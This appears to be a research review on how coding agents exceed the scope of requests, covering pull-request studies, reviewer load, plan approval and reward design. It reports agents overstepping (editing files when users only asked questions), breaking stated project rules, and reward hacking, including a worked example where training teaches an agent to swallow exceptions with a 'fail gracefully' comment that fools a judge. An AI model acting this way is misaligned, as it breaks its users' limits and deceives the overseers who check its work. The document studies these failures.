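Suppose a developer labels 100 patches with one reviewer's verdicts, and 60 of the patches are good. If the reviewer rejects 32% of the good ones and all the bad ones, the developer will have 59 "reject" labels, 19 of them wrong. A majority vote of three such reviewers would still reject 24% of the good patches, even if their errors were independent, and would take three times as much reviewer time.

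Recording why the reviewer objected would take less effort. A second person can check an objection such as "hides connection errors from callers", whereas a bare "reject" could reflect either that problem or the reviewer's taste. Maintainer-written rubrics have the same advantage.

### Why projects merge or reject agents' pull requests

Decisions in live projects are even harder to interpret. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, started from 9,799 pull requests by five coding agents that people had reviewed, and read 717 of them closely:

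| Outcome | What the record shows | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected (353) | The change failed checks or didn't work | 126 (35.7%) |
| | A workflow reason, such as a duplicate or inactivity | 110 (31.2%) |
| | No visible reason | 117 (33.1%) |
| Merged (364) | No revision in response to review | 288 (79.1%) |
| | The agent revised it after feedback | 28 (7.7%) |
| | A reviewer edited it before merging | 28 (7.7%) |
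| | Unclear | 20 (5.5%) |

Peralta and colleagues conclude that rejections overstate agents' errors. They are right about the workflow cases, but the cases without a visible reason may or may not have been the agent's fault. Agents' failures would explain 36% of the rejections if none of those cases were the agent's fault, and 69% if all of them were.

A working patch that a maintainer rejected for renaming too much doesn't fit well into any of these categories, so the study gives no rate for breaches of scope. The merged pull requests offer a hint, since reviewers who stepped in commonly dealt with missing tests, the configuration of automated checks or the project's conventions, and less often with the core of the change.

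Smaller studies show a similar mixture. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 326 bug fixes by agents that projects had closed without merging. The most common reason, at 22.1%, was that another pull request had already solved the problem, followed by failed tests at 18.1%. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) examined 60 pull requests, chosen partly by hand, and attributes rejections mainly to conflicts over design and breakdowns in coordination.

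Whether a change is merged also depends heavily on the project. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' performance fixes, the strongest correlate of merging was how the repository had treated agents' earlier pull requests. The fix's description, tests and measurements made no detectable difference, although projects were more likely to merge fixes that removed code. The same patch could therefore count as a success in one project and a failure in another, for reasons that have little to do with the patch.

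### Less attention for each change

All of this assumes that somebody reads the change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the company had about 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer had doubled. The median pull request had also grown, from 35 to 61 lines.

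| Share of pull requests with... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Even among pull requests that a person reviewed, the share with a comment fell from about 44% to 31%. A reviewer can read carefully and approve without commenting, but reviewers with twice the load are unlikely to have read everything as carefully as before.

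*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Asked what had changed since AI began to help write code, 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 19% said they did so less often. 60% said they saw changes that were too large more often, and 13% said less often. One developer said of people who submit changes that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

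The survey also asked reviewers about two of the norms. 39% said that code that reimplements existing functions had become more common, and 26% said it had become less common, though the difference was only marginally significant. Reviewers reported no clear change in code that ignores the project's style or architecture. These are impressions from the 9% of invited people who took part, but they fit the evidence that agents follow visible patterns better than they find existing helpers.

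Most respondents (71%) said their reviewing had shifted towards design and intent. If automated checks handle formatting and simple bugs, this is a good use of people's time. But reviewers also have to work harder to discover the intent, since 49% said authors who couldn't explain a change had become more common, while 26% said they had become less common. One developer often asked authors whether they had meant to include some speculative extra, and they often said no.

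AI reviewers haven't clearly solved the problem. Developers in the survey thought AI improved the speed and quality of their reviews, but those who used it had no less difficulty keeping up. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, pull requests from people rose about 8% and those from bots about 5%, which left maintainers with more work overall.

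#### Minutes per change

Direct measurements of review time per change are scarce, and Peralta and colleagues say they couldn't measure how much effort reviewers' interventions took. The median respondent in Newman and colleagues' survey spends 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews. If that covers 20 changes, each gets roughly 18 to 30 minutes. If the number of changes doubles and the hours stay the same, each gets 9 to 15 minutes.

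At $60 an hour, a 20-minute review costs $20, about 11 times the price of the nine calls to a learned judge in the earlier example. How much of that time a check takes depends on the norm. A reviewer can notice the new timeout in client.py within seconds, but checking the 35 callers that rely on the old one could easily take the whole 20 minutes. A hurried reviewer will probably skip the callers, where a human check is most useful.

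Volunteers have less time to spare. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) reports that Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. At 20 minutes each, a single pass through 500 pull requests would take about 167 hours, or four weeks of full-time work. Lamb still sees a lot of code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or a problem that nobody has.

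### Project policies

DataFusion's maintainers used to give every contributor a proper review, because opening a pull request took effort and showed commitment. An agent can now produce a pull request from a short prompt, so Lamb argues that reviewers should match their effort to the author's.

The Rust compiler team's *Proposal*, a draft policy, lists warning signs for reviewers, including needlessly long descriptions, code unrelated to its stated purpose, and an author who misunderstands what the existing code does. A reviewer who sees them may ask for a version that is easier to review, cut the description, or close the pull request without defending the decision at length. According to the draft, generative AI has made such contributions easy to produce, but the warning signs apply to human work too.

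Formal policies on AI are still uncommon. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found them in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of these policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required authors to disclose their use of AI.

Requiring human involvement seems more useful for scope than requiring disclosure. A reviewer can't tell from a "written with AI" label whether anyone wanted a 30-second timeout. An author who has to understand and defend the patch would need a reason for the timeout, and might remove it before anyone else had to read it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, the most popular measure outside AI tooling was expecting authors to review their own changes first. However, respondents were asked only which measures they found helpful, and the survey didn't test whether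 they worked.

### When nobody reads the diff

Some teams have given up human review. Newman and colleagues quote the company StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents say that people must not review code. At the startup Manji describes, more than a quarter of the merges in one two-week period had only approvals that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account, and it's impossible to tell from the records whether a person made those decisions.

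The trend varies. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that public GitHub projects review fewer of agents' pull requests than of people's, but the share without a review has been falling.

The best argument for reading less is that nothing obvious broke at the company with the doubled load. Reverts stayed flat, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-labelled change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is somewhat reassuring about serious bugs that show up quickly. But a second backoff function is unlikely to get a commit reverted, and a swallowed exception may do no visible harm until a server fails.

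Some of the norms would matter less without human readers, since small diffs are partly for the reviewer's benefit and consistent names partly help people navigate the code. The norms on defaults and error handling would matter just as much, because they protect users and other code. Reuse would also matter just as much, because an agent that fixes one copy of a function can miss the other.

Design intent might suffer most when reviewers approve changes without comment. Constraints like SWE-Shield's come from reviewers' comments, so without new comments, a project's future agents and judges will have less to learn from.

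## Plans agreed in advance and written project rules

A reviewer who objects to a finished diff explains what they wanted after the agent has done the work. A plan agreement moves that conversation to the start. It is a description of the intended change that a person approves before the agent edits anything, and the procedure usually goes like this:

1. The agent reads the relevant code without editing it, and asks about anything the code doesn't settle.
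2. It proposes what it will change and what it will leave alone.
3. A person amends the proposal and approves it.
4. The agent makes the change.
5. A person or a program compares the diff with the plan.

### Plan modes, specifications and context files

Several coding agents have a plan mode for the first three steps. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that in Claude Code's version, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore, asks questions and writes a plan file, but doesn't edit the source code. Anthropic suggests it for features that need edits across many files. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a similar feature for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, and tells users to skip it for obvious bug fixes, renames and changes with one clear path.

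Specification-first tools split the plan into several documents. GitHub Spec Kit and Kiro produce a specification, then a technical plan, then a task list, and the developer reviews each one before the tool generates the next (Felder, Cena and Chen, *WAYPOINT*, 2026).

Agents load context files such as AGENTS.md at the start of each session, so these files apply to every task in a project. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public repositories that have one. A context file can include a rule against changing defaults without asking, but it can't determine whether a particular retry needs a longer timeout.

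Blocking edits during planning is safer than trusting the agent to wait. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real Claude Code sessions, cut each one off partway, and had a language model play the user from there. In one scenario, the user asked only "how" and "why" questions and never requested a change. Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15, and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When the user in one session asked why the agent had chosen a silent fallback instead of letting the run fail, Kimi K3 agreed with the implied criticism and edited three files.

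These rates may overstate the problem. A person who checked ten of the verdicts disagreed with three, because the agent had edited only comments or documentation. Still, someone reviewing a plan will ask many questions like "why 30 seconds?", and these shouldn't prompt the agent to start editing. Anthropic also lets users write deny rules, which block chosen tools in every mode.

### A plan for client.py

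Suppose the agent that added the retry to client.py had first sent the maintainer this plan:

```
Task: retry when the server returns 503

Only `client.py` will change. `fetch` will resend the request up to three times after a 503, and a new function, `backoff_delay`, will set pauses of 1, 2 and 4 seconds. The default timeout will rise from 10 to 30 seconds because a struggling server may answer slowly.

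Will leave alone:
4. What callers get when a request fails for any other reason.
5. Everything not listed above.

Effect on callers: fetch may take about 127 seconds instead of 10.
```

The maintainer deletes item 3 and asks why the agent doesn't use the project's `backoff`. The agent answers that `backoff` waits too long for a web page, and the maintainer accepts the new function. The maintainer also notices from the last line that any retry makes the wait longer, and so limits the whole call to 10 seconds.

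The other two excesses probably wouldn't appear in a plan, because they arise during editing. An agent might add `except Exception` when it notices, halfway through the loop, that a retry can fail too. It might rename `mk_headers` just because it has read that line. The plan still helps, because both edits now depart from something the maintainer approved:

| Edit in the original patch | Likely to be in the plan? | How the agreement helps |
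|---|---|---|
| New timeout | Yes, if the agent has already decided on it | The maintainer deletes it before any editing |
| `backoff_delay` | Yes, because a retry needs a pause | The agent has to justify it |
| `except Exception` and `return None` | No | It breaks item 4, which a test with a dead server can show |
| Four renamings | No | They break item 5, which a program can check by comparing names |

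The agreement also makes mechanical checks more useful. Once the maintainer has approved a plan that keeps the timeout at 10 seconds, a program can reject any other value.

### Nobody lists what they take for granted

The case for plan agreements is that they make an implicit norm explicit, so people and programs can check it. Making the norm explicit has worked well for permission, since Claude Code stopped overstepping in Qu and colleagues' scenarios once the prompt stated what it was allowed to touch.

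One objection is that people can't write down expectations they aren't aware of. Few maintainers would think to add "don't rename functions" to a request for a retry. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, one of whom said some constraints existed only "in someone's head". Another described a plan that depended on a connection the network didn't allow. The restriction was documented deep in another team's wiki.

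But a maintainer reviewing a plan only has to notice that something in it is wrong, which is usually easier than listing everything from memory, and the agent can ask about the rest. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) tested this with spreadsheets instead of code. People using a plan mode stated more requirements, in more detail, before the agent edited anything, and 82% of their follow-up details came in answers to the agent's questions. Without the plan mode, people stated over 41% of their requirements as corrections to edits the agent had already made.

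A line like item 5 also helps, because it excludes additions nobody anticipated. It needs some flexibility, since the retry can't work without `import time`, and an agent may find while editing that the task requires more than it expected. The agent should ask again about anything beyond such details.

Item 5 does little to control how the agent carries out the changes it listed. In the FrontierCode task, a plan to "add `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning" would fit both versions of the code, including the one the maintainer rejected. A closed list therefore protects defaults and limits refactoring, but somebody still has to spot problems with reuse and design intent.

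The value of a plan agreed in advance depends on people reading it. Six of the ten practitioners skimmed plans, limited their reading time or passed through the review, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Felder and colleagues also cite HULA, an earlier system in which engineers approved 82% of the generated plans. This could mean that the plans were good or that the engineers read them quickly.

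### How well agents follow stated rules

The other objection is that agents often break even stated rules. *ANCHOR*, published in October 2026, tests this with 358 tasks from 23 repositories. Each task has about eight constraints on average, such as editing only the files in one folder or reproducing a bug before fixing it. The benchmark covers 19 configurations, each pairing a model with one of two agent programs.

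The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.8 in the program Cline, met 70.1% of the individual constraints but passed the whole checklist on only 19.0% of tasks. The second figure sounds worse than it is because, as in SWE-Shield, one miss fails the whole task. An agent that met each of eight independent constraints 70% of the time would meet all eight only about 6% of the time. The checklist also includes conditions on order and priority, and a low-priority constraint counts as failed even if the request allowed the agent to sacrifice it.

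Scope and style were among the easier categories. The table shows averages for seven models in both agent programs, not including Opus:

| What the constraints cover | Average share met |
|---|---|
| Scope and size of the change | 66.6% |
| Code style | 65.7% |
| Implementation, including error handling | 63.9% |
| Testing | 56.6% |
| Use of tools | 55.7% |
| Workflow, such as the order of steps | 50.1% |
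| Reporting | 41.0% |

Agents therefore broke about a third of the scope constraints they were given. That is much worse than in the studies where stating the scope stopped agents from overstepping, perhaps because those requests had one boundary and these have several unrelated rules. The model that judged the less mechanical constraints agreed with a panel of engineers 89.4% of the time, and most of its errors were too lenient, so the true compliance rates may be a little lower than the table shows.

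The researchers also had a language model label the likely reason for each failure. For workflow and testing constraints, the most common label was that the agent hadn't noticed the constraint. For scope constraints, it was that the agent had prioritized something else. These labels are guesses from the record of the run, but they suggest different remedies. Reminders might help with rules that an agent overlooks, while a rule that it knowingly sets aside needs a block or a check afterwards.

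#### Rules in context files

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied real commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. They extracted instructions from projects' context files and had a language model write a program to check each one. They could test 2,053 instructions against at least one relevant commit. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits, but they followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and 37.3% of them never.

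Part of this split comes from small samples. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, and about a quarter had only one, so the rate for those with only one had to be 0% or 100%. But the split was nearly as sharp among instructions with at least five commits.

The checking programs are a bigger problem. The researchers inspected 94 of them and found that only 71.3% correctly implemented their instruction. A common mistake was to treat an example in the context file as a requirement, which understates how often agents comply. Many programs also passed a commit when they found nothing to check, which overstates it. The programs compared whole files instead of the changed lines, so an agent could be marked as failing for a fault that was already there.

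On average, agents followed 38.2% of architecture instructions, compared with 63.6% of those about implementation details. This fits the pattern for design intent, where supplying the relevant constraints reduced violations only slightly. But there were only 40 architecture instructions, and the difference isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Gloaguen and colleagues are more positive about whether agents follow instructions. In their experiments, agents used the uv package manager 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. But an instruction to use a named tool is about the easiest kind to follow, and it rarely conflicts with finishing the task.

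#### Whether context files help

Context files don't seem to help agents pass tests. Gloaguen and colleagues ran four agents on 138 tasks from projects whose developers had written such files. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which is not statistically significant. Model-generated files slightly lowered it and made runs more than 20% more expensive. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) also found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex. The agents mostly failed because they implemented features badly, not because they lacked facts about the repository.

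We can learn little about scope from these results, because a rule such as Jinja's requirement for a changelog entry can be worth following without affecting any test. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out general descriptions of the repository and including only what the agent couldn't learn elsewhere, such as unusual conventions. For client.py, "web pages call `fetch` and need an answer within 10 seconds" would be a good line, because it gives the agent both a limit and the reason for it, and applies to both the timeout and the retry.

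### Whether agents keep to an approved plan

Felder and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on approved plans. They built Waypoint, a tool that presents a plan as a structured document. The document lists what is out of scope and labels each assumption with its supporting evidence, and the developer can comment on any line. Sixteen developers each planned two features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Agents then implemented all 32 plans without further help.

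The researchers traced 51 requests that the developers had added during planning, concerning behaviour, implementation or tests:

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average time to review and revise the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Average time to implement it | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
| Average cost of the implementation | $3.29 | $4.15 |

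With the ordinary plan mode, six of the seven broken agreements concerned tests, final checks or working in small steps. The seventh concerned a refactoring. A developer didn't want the agent to edit 83 places in the code individually, so the plan introduced a shared module for them. The agent created the module but used it in only one place and edited the others separately across 34 files. In one of the two Waypoint failures, the agent set the order of a list after the page had loaded, which the plan had explicitly ruled out.

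All 32 implementations passed the researchers' tests for the features, including one that stopped before making any of the planned changes to the web and mobile apps. Passing the tests therefore doesn't show that an agent kept to its plan.

Waypoint's advantage is promising but uncertain. The requests came from only 13 developers, and those made in Waypoint were different from the others, so they may have been easier to carry out. Waypoint also told the agent to record evidence for each criterion it could check, which may have mattered more than the format of the plan. The study measured whether agents did what they had agreed to, not whether they also made changes nobody had requested, such as renaming functions.

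Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied a simpler kind of plan on a larger scale. They told agents to find the bug, reproduce it, patch it and validate the patch, and compared this plan with seven variations in 21,120 runs. How closely agents followed the plan varied by model. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and helped agents solve more issues, and this simple measure could also work for approved plans. A poor plan did more harm than no plan. These were general instructions that no user had approved for the task, and the models were fairly weak, so the results are only a rough guide.

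### What approval costs

At the $60 an hour used earlier for reviews, 8.2 minutes of planning costs about $8 and 18 minutes costs $18, nearly as much as a 20-minute review of the finished diff. The developer could do something else while the agent revises the plan, but switching between tasks takes time too. In the spreadsheet study, planning raised the average time per task from 8.8 to 10.4 minutes and the number of turns from 3.6 to 5.3, though the model used fewer tokens because it had less to redo.

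Developers spent part of the extra time in Waypoint on more thorough review. They made 83 separate requests, questions and comments, compared with 54 in the ordinary plan mode, and 20 of these asked for tests or evidence, compared with 6. They were also more willing to let the agent proceed. But they did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan, so some of their confidence may have come from the presentation.

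Whether planning saves time overall depends on how often it prevents a second review. If a second review takes 20 minutes, a plan that takes 2 minutes to agree saves time if it prevents one in more than 10% of tasks. A plan that takes 8.2 minutes must prevent one in more than 41%. The longer plan is more likely to save time on large features, because their diffs take longer to review and there is more to misunderstand. This calculation applies only if somebody still reads the diff. One practitioner barely read it after seeing the plan, which is risky when agents depart from plans as often as they did in the ordinary plan mode.

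xAI advises against planning small, clear changes like the retry in client.py, and a developer would be right not to spend 18 minutes planning it. A standing rule could provide much of the benefit of a plan with fewer interruptions. Under this rule, the agent would do what the request requires, leave everything else alone, and ask before departing from either. It could then start on the retry immediately and stop only to ask about the timeout.

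## Turning these norms into training labels and rewards

A standing rule helps only while the agent follows it. Training could make the same behaviour habitual, so that an agent leaves `DEFAULT_TIMEOUT` alone without a reminder. This training needs labels or rewards, which developers have to get from the same fallible sources: tests, size limits, learned judges and reviewers.

Errors in these sources do more harm in training than in filtering. A judge that wrongly accepts a finished patch during filtering lets through one bad patch, but the same mistake in a reward also makes the model more likely to write similar patches.

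### Random errors and errors an agent can learn

Suppose the reward is 1 when a checker accepts a change and 0 when it rejects it. Let m be the share of breaches that the checker misses, and f the share of acceptable changes on which it raises a false alarm:

```
average reward for an acceptable change = 1 − f
average reward for a breach             = m
difference between them:              J = 1 − m − f
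```

GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so only the differences between their rewards matter. J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a coin toss. Based on the earlier figures, J is about 0.62 for Google's judge with edited rubrics and 0.19 for Meta's.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. As long as J is positive, random errors mostly just slow training down. Missed violations seem to do slightly more harm than false alarms. In the Python experiments of *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a model trained with a perfect checker scored 20.8. With a checker whose J was 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false alarms and 14.6 when most were missed violations.

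In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) deliberately corrupted test results while training a model on short Python problems. Reversing all the results for a task 20% of the time lowered the score by less than one percentage point, though a loss of almost three points is within the margin of error. They also replaced the tests with a model that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with a large model as the judge and 0.704 with a small one. Each judge result comes from a single run.

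A checker's error is much more dangerous when the agent can control what triggers it. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". After training, only 0.6% of answers were correct, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it, because honest answers earned about as much reward.

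### Rewards for small edits

The simplest addition to a test-based reward is a penalty for large edits. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, first showed why one might want it. When they trained models to repair small programs and rewarded only correctness, the repairs got better but also much larger. Their own reward is:

```
edit cost = lines inserted, deleted or replaced / lines in the faulty program

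reward = 0                 if the repair fails the tests
         1                 if it passes, but too few attempts in its group do
         1 − β × penalty   if it passes, and enough of the group does too
```

The penalty lies between 0 and 1 and rises with how far a repair's edit cost exceeds the average for the correct attempts in its group. In the best setting, the threshold for enough correct attempts was 80% of the group and the penalty's weight, β, was 0.05, so a correct repair with a large edit cost still earned at least 0.95. Such a small penalty can work because GRPO scales rewards by their spread within the group, and when every attempt passes, the rewards differ only by edit cost.

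The table shows results for the larger of their two models. Verilog is a language for designing circuits.

| Training | Passes tests (Python / Verilog) | Passes with an edit no larger than the reference fix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% / 57.4% | 60.7% / 36.7% |
| Reward for correctness only | 89.8% / 68.4% | 47.4% / 8.5% |
| Reward with edit penalty | 91.2% / 68.7% | 81.6% / 68.1% |

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, use a harsher formula. Excess is the size of the model's edit minus the size of the known smallest fix, each as a share of the function's tokens:

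```
reward = −0.2           if the repair fails the tests
         0.1 − excess   if it passes
```

A working repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scores lower than a broken one. That would be a strange rule for a maintainer to adopt, but it did no visible harm here. The researchers compared this reward with three kinds of training on fixed examples, using a 4-billion-parameter model and types of bug that it hadn't met in training:

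| Method | Passes tests | Average excess | Change on a general coding benchmark (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the known smallest fixes | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 |
| Imitate the model's own smallest correct repairs | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 |
| Prefer its smallest correct repair to its largest | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with the reward above | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 |

When the reward was for correctness only, the average excess was 0.189. The trained model also made smaller edits when trying to fix real Java bugs, though it fixed only 7% of them.

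Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *PAFT*, change the training loss instead of adding a reward. They align the faulty and fixed code, find the tokens that the fix keeps, and give those tokens double weight:

```
loss = sum of (weight × surprise) / sum of weights

weight = 2 for a token the fix copies from the old code
         1 for any other token
```

In one PAFT example, the only fault is a `break` that should be `continue`. A model trained with ordinary fine-tuning fixed the bug but added an unnecessary check for empty text, while the PAFT-trained model changed only that word. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the full method raised one model's success rate on Defects4J, a set of real Java bugs, from 6.1% to 10.1% and cut the average edit from 93.5 characters to 80.7. Raising the weight to 4 made both results worse, probably because the model then learned too little about the tokens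 that have to change.

All three papers deal with small, localised bugs, where the best fix is nearly always short. Zhu, Lim and Kan found that for such bugs, simply asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 across 50 model settings and slightly raised the pass rate.

#### What edit size misses

Edit size measures needless refactoring fairly well but the other norms poorly. Changing the timeout from 10 to 30 replaces a single token, so if client.py has 500 tokens, the formula above deducts 0.002. Wrapping `fetch` in `except Exception` increases the deduction only a little. For design intent, the penalty can favour the wrong answer, as in Django, where the rejected `distinct()` fix added one call and the `Exists()` query was longer.

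A size penalty may still reduce some of these faults indirectly, by teaching the model to write less code. Of 530 very large repairs that Zhu, Lim and Kan examined, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 35% changed outputs or side effects. The penalty would also discourage the model from writing tests, so test files shouldn't count towards the size.

#### Learning to do too little

Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, trained a model to edit functions in Rust, another programming language. Their reward multiplies a score for size by a score for results:

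```
size score   = 1 / (1 + 0.33 × model's edit size / developer's edit size)
result score = 0.2 if the code builds
               + 0.4 × share of old tests passed
               + 0.4 × share of new tests passed
```

The training about halved the size of the model's edits, measured roughly as the number of changed characters times the number of changed lines, and usually raised its success rate. But the model returned the function unchanged in 20% of cases and often failed to apply a requested renaming throughout the code.

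The formula helps to explain this. If the unchanged function still builds, it scores about 1 for size and 0.6 for results, or 0.6 in total. A perfect edit as large as the developer's scores 0.75. A perfect edit that changes 1.5 times as many characters and lines as the developer's scores 0.57, which is less than the unchanged function. In the evaluation, most unchanged functions didn't build, so this can't be the whole explanation. Giving no reward unless at least some of the new tests pass could remove the incentive to leave the function unchanged.

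### Judge scores as rewards

A judge can score the norms that edit size misses, but there is little evidence yet on training coding agents this way. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used a rubric-based judge to select runs for fine-tuning. This improved results on new tasks, but the paper left reinforcement learning for later. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) used judge scores as rewards on SWE-bench. The share of patches that weren't empty and ran without an error rose by 17.5% over the baseline, but such patches can still be incorrect or out of scope.

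*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the risk with a simple equation:

```
judge's score = true quality + bias + noise
```

Averaging over many attempts cancels out noise in a judge's scores but not bias, and a model can raise its score by producing more of whatever the judge is biased towards.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this on medical and science questions. At regular intervals, they calculated what share of the rubric criteria that the training judge had newly begun to mark as met were rejected by all three stronger judges. With a weak training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on the science questions. With a strong training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

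In a third of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. Code rubrics have many such criteria. An agent could get credit for "uses the project's `backoff` and caps the delay" by using `backoff` without capping the delay.

A better judge doesn't fix gaps in the rubric. Even after training with the strong judge, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. A rubric for client.py that rewards tests, documentation and error handling but doesn't cover unrequested changes could easily have the same effect. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes looking for such weaknesses before training starts, much as FrontierCode does by hand in its hack reports.

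### Three rewards for client.py

Not counting blank lines, the original patch to client.py changes 40 lines, and the revised patch from the rubric example changes 11. The revised patch, called the clean patch here, keeps only the retry and what it needs. A third patch adds only the new timeout to the clean patch.

The first reward is 1 for passing the tests. The second deducts 0.01 for each changed line. The third is 1 only if the tests pass and a judge accepts the patch. The judge catches 80% of breaches and wrongly rejects 10% of acceptable patches. For now, its errors are random.

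| Patch | Tests only | Tests and edit size | Tests and judge (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Clean | 1 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Clean, plus the new timeout | 1 | 0.87 | 0.20 |

Tests alone don't distinguish between the patches. The edit penalty clearly favours the clean patch over the original, but raising the timeout barely lowers the score. An agent that raised the timeout and wrote the loop three lines shorter would score 0.90 and beat the clean patch. The judge distinguishes the clean patch from both of the others.

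Now suppose the judge's errors aren't random. It catches every breach except one kind, where the agent swallows exceptions and adds the comment "fail gracefully". It always accepts those patches. It also rejects one clean patch in ten because it thinks the error handling looks incomplete. At the start, 50% of the model's patches are clean, 10% have the comment and 40% contain other breaches, so the judge still catches 80% of breaches. A simple model of training lets each kind of patch grow in proportion to its reward:

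```
new share = old share × its average reward / average reward of all patches
```

| Rounds of training | Patches the judge accepts | Clean patches | Patches that swallow exceptions with the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 92% | 82% | 18% |
| 10 | 94% | 64% | 36% |
| 20 | 96% | 38% | 62% |
| 30 | 98% | 17% | 83% |

The first round improves the patches. After that, the reward keeps rising while the patches get worse. If the judge's misses had been random, only about 1% of patches would have contained a breach after three rounds. If the judge had only filtered the original model's patches, 18% of the accepted patches would have contained a breach with either kind of miss.

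Real training is messier than this example, in which the judge catches none of the remaining breaches after one round. The 80% figure is already useless by then, and people would notice only by labeling fresh patches during training. Adding the edit penalty wouldn't help much, because swallowing the exception takes three lines and is penalized 0.03, less than the 0.1 it gains from the judge. A test with a dead server would catch every breach of this kind.

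### Preferences from reviews and merges

Developers can also learn from what people do with a change. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison between versions, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent dissatisfied replies 3.13% less often. These signals are useful, but an edit that swallows an exception can stay in a codebase for months because nobody has noticed the problem.

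Merge decisions have a similar weakness. They depend on the patch, but also on the project, the reviewer and duplicate pull requests, so a reward for merging would train the agent on all of these factors.

Preference training uses pairs of answers instead of single verdicts. The most common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one:

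```
loss = −log sigmoid(β × (gain of preferred answer − gain of rejected answer))

gain = how much training has raised the answer's log-probability
```

Here β sets how strongly each pair counts. Review comments could supply good pairs. Suppose a reviewer asks why a timeout changed, and the author restores the old value. The versions before and after the comment come from the same task, project and reviewer, and differ only in the edit that the reviewer disliked. The pair therefore identifies the unwanted edit much more clearly than a "rejected" label on a 40-line patch.

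Training pairs built from review comments would cover some norms better than others. In Bacchelli and Bird's sample, reviewers objected to unnecessary code far more often than to exception handling. A model trained on comments like these would learn much more about tidiness than about handling failures, unless the developers collected more examples of failure handling.

### Removing unneeded edits from training examples

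Goel and colleagues recommend deleting the code that the tests don't need from successful runs before training a model to imitate them, though they didn't test this. Their results suggest that raising pass rates alone won't stop models from leaving unneeded code. Across 18 models, the share of needed code was unrelated to the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, and on the longer tasks of DeepSWE, the models that solved more also left more unneeded code.

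The danger is that what counts as unneeded would again depend on the tests. The researchers' probes showed that the developer's own patch often behaves the same way as code that the tests don't require. Deleting all such code would introduce a systematic bias rather than random noise, teaching the model to leave out behaviour that developers want but don't test.

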